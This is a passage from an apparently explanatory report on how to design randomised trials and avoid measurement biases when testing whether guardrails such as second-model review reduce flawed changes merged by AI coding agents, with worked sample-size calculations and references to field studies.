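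The company wants to know whether an additional guardrail, such as review by a second model, lowers the share of merged changes with a confirmed flaw. It expects the share to fall from 40% to 30%. When a developer gives the agent a task, a program randomly assigns the task to run with or without the guardrail. Both groups use the same model and harness, and both keep the sandbox, because removing it for a trial would be reckless. After the merge, reviewers examine every change in the same way, without knowing which group it came from.

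The company accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of changes in each group:

```text
n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.8416 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² ÷ 0.10²
  = [1.3221 + 0.5646]² ÷ 0.01
  ≈ 356
```

The 0.35 is the average of the two shares, and 0.65 is 1 minus that average. The factor 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.8416 from the 80% chance. The trial needs about 712 changes in total, or 12 weeks at 60 changes a week. If the guardrail works as expected, reviewers will find about 142 flawed changes in one group and 107 in the other.

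A pilot with 50 changes per group would miss the same improvement about four times in five. The required number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Share of changes with a flaw, without and with the guardrail | Changes needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 82 |
| 40% and 30% | 356 |
| 40% and 35% | 1,471 |
| 4% and 3% | 5,301 |

The last row has the same relative improvement as the second, a quarter fewer flawed changes, but a trial would need about 15 times as many changes to measure it. Stolen keys and deleted databases are much rarer still, so few companies could run a trial large enough to measure them.

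If tasks are assigned at random, a developer who sees the guardrail's findings on one task may write a better prompt on a later task where the guardrail is off, which makes the guardrail look less effective than it is. Randomising by developer avoids most of this but requires a larger trial, because changes by the same person tend to resemble each other. With 20 changes per developer and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number of changes needed in each group grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 694, or 35 developers.

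Only a comparison of whole teams can show whether a guardrail changes how much code people produce, because in a trial by task the program fixes the number of tasks in each group.

### Three sources of bias

Most companies will compare flaw counts from one quarter to the next instead of running a trial, and changing scanners can make that comparison misleading. Suppose that in both quarters 30 of every 100 changes contain a flaw. If the old scanner detects 50% of them and the new one detects 80%, the recorded number rises from 15 to 24 even though the code is no worse. The company should run both scanners on the same changes for a while, or rescan the old code with the new scanner.

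Teams that volunteer for a guardrail are often the careful ones, so comparing them with other teams can exaggerate its effect. If volunteers had flaws in 20% of their changes before the guardrail and 18% afterwards, while the other teams stayed at 40%, comparing 18% with 40% suggests an improvement of 22 points, although the volunteers improved by only two. Comparing each group's change over time removes much of this bias, but the careful teams might have improved anyway.

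Unlabelled AI code distorts comparisons between the flaw rates of agents and people. Suppose a company's agents and people each make 200 changes, and 30% of the agents' changes are flawed but only 20% of the people's, a gap of 10 points. If half of the agents' changes carry no label and the company counts them as human work, the apparent human rate rises to 70 flawed changes out of 300, or 23.3%, and the gap shrinks to 6.7 points. Separate accounts for agents solve much of this problem, but they don't identify AI code that a developer copies from a chat window.

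### Field studies of guardrails

The closest published studies each lack part of the comparison. The New York City threat modelling study had no comparison group, Anthropic's test of approval prompts used staged sessions, and the experiments on security prompts took place outside any company's normal work.

Anthropic's case studies describe real use but have no comparison group without the controls. Sonar's figures also come from real code, and Villa reports about 1,200 security issues per million lines from unverified coding models. However, that number comes from Sonar's own analysis, which has no matching group to show what verification would have changed.

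METR's trial suggests that a randomised field study of guardrails is feasible. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real tasks that 16 developers had chosen from their own projects. It would be simple to randomise the use of a guardrail instead, though 246 tasks would be too few to detect a fall from 40% to 30%.

A company that plans to introduce a guardrail everywhere can compare teams with and without it at little extra cost by introducing it in stages. If it has 12 teams and can equip three each month, it should choose the order at random, so that the order doesn't depend on a team's enthusiasm or a manager's preference. For three months, the teams still waiting serve as the comparison group.
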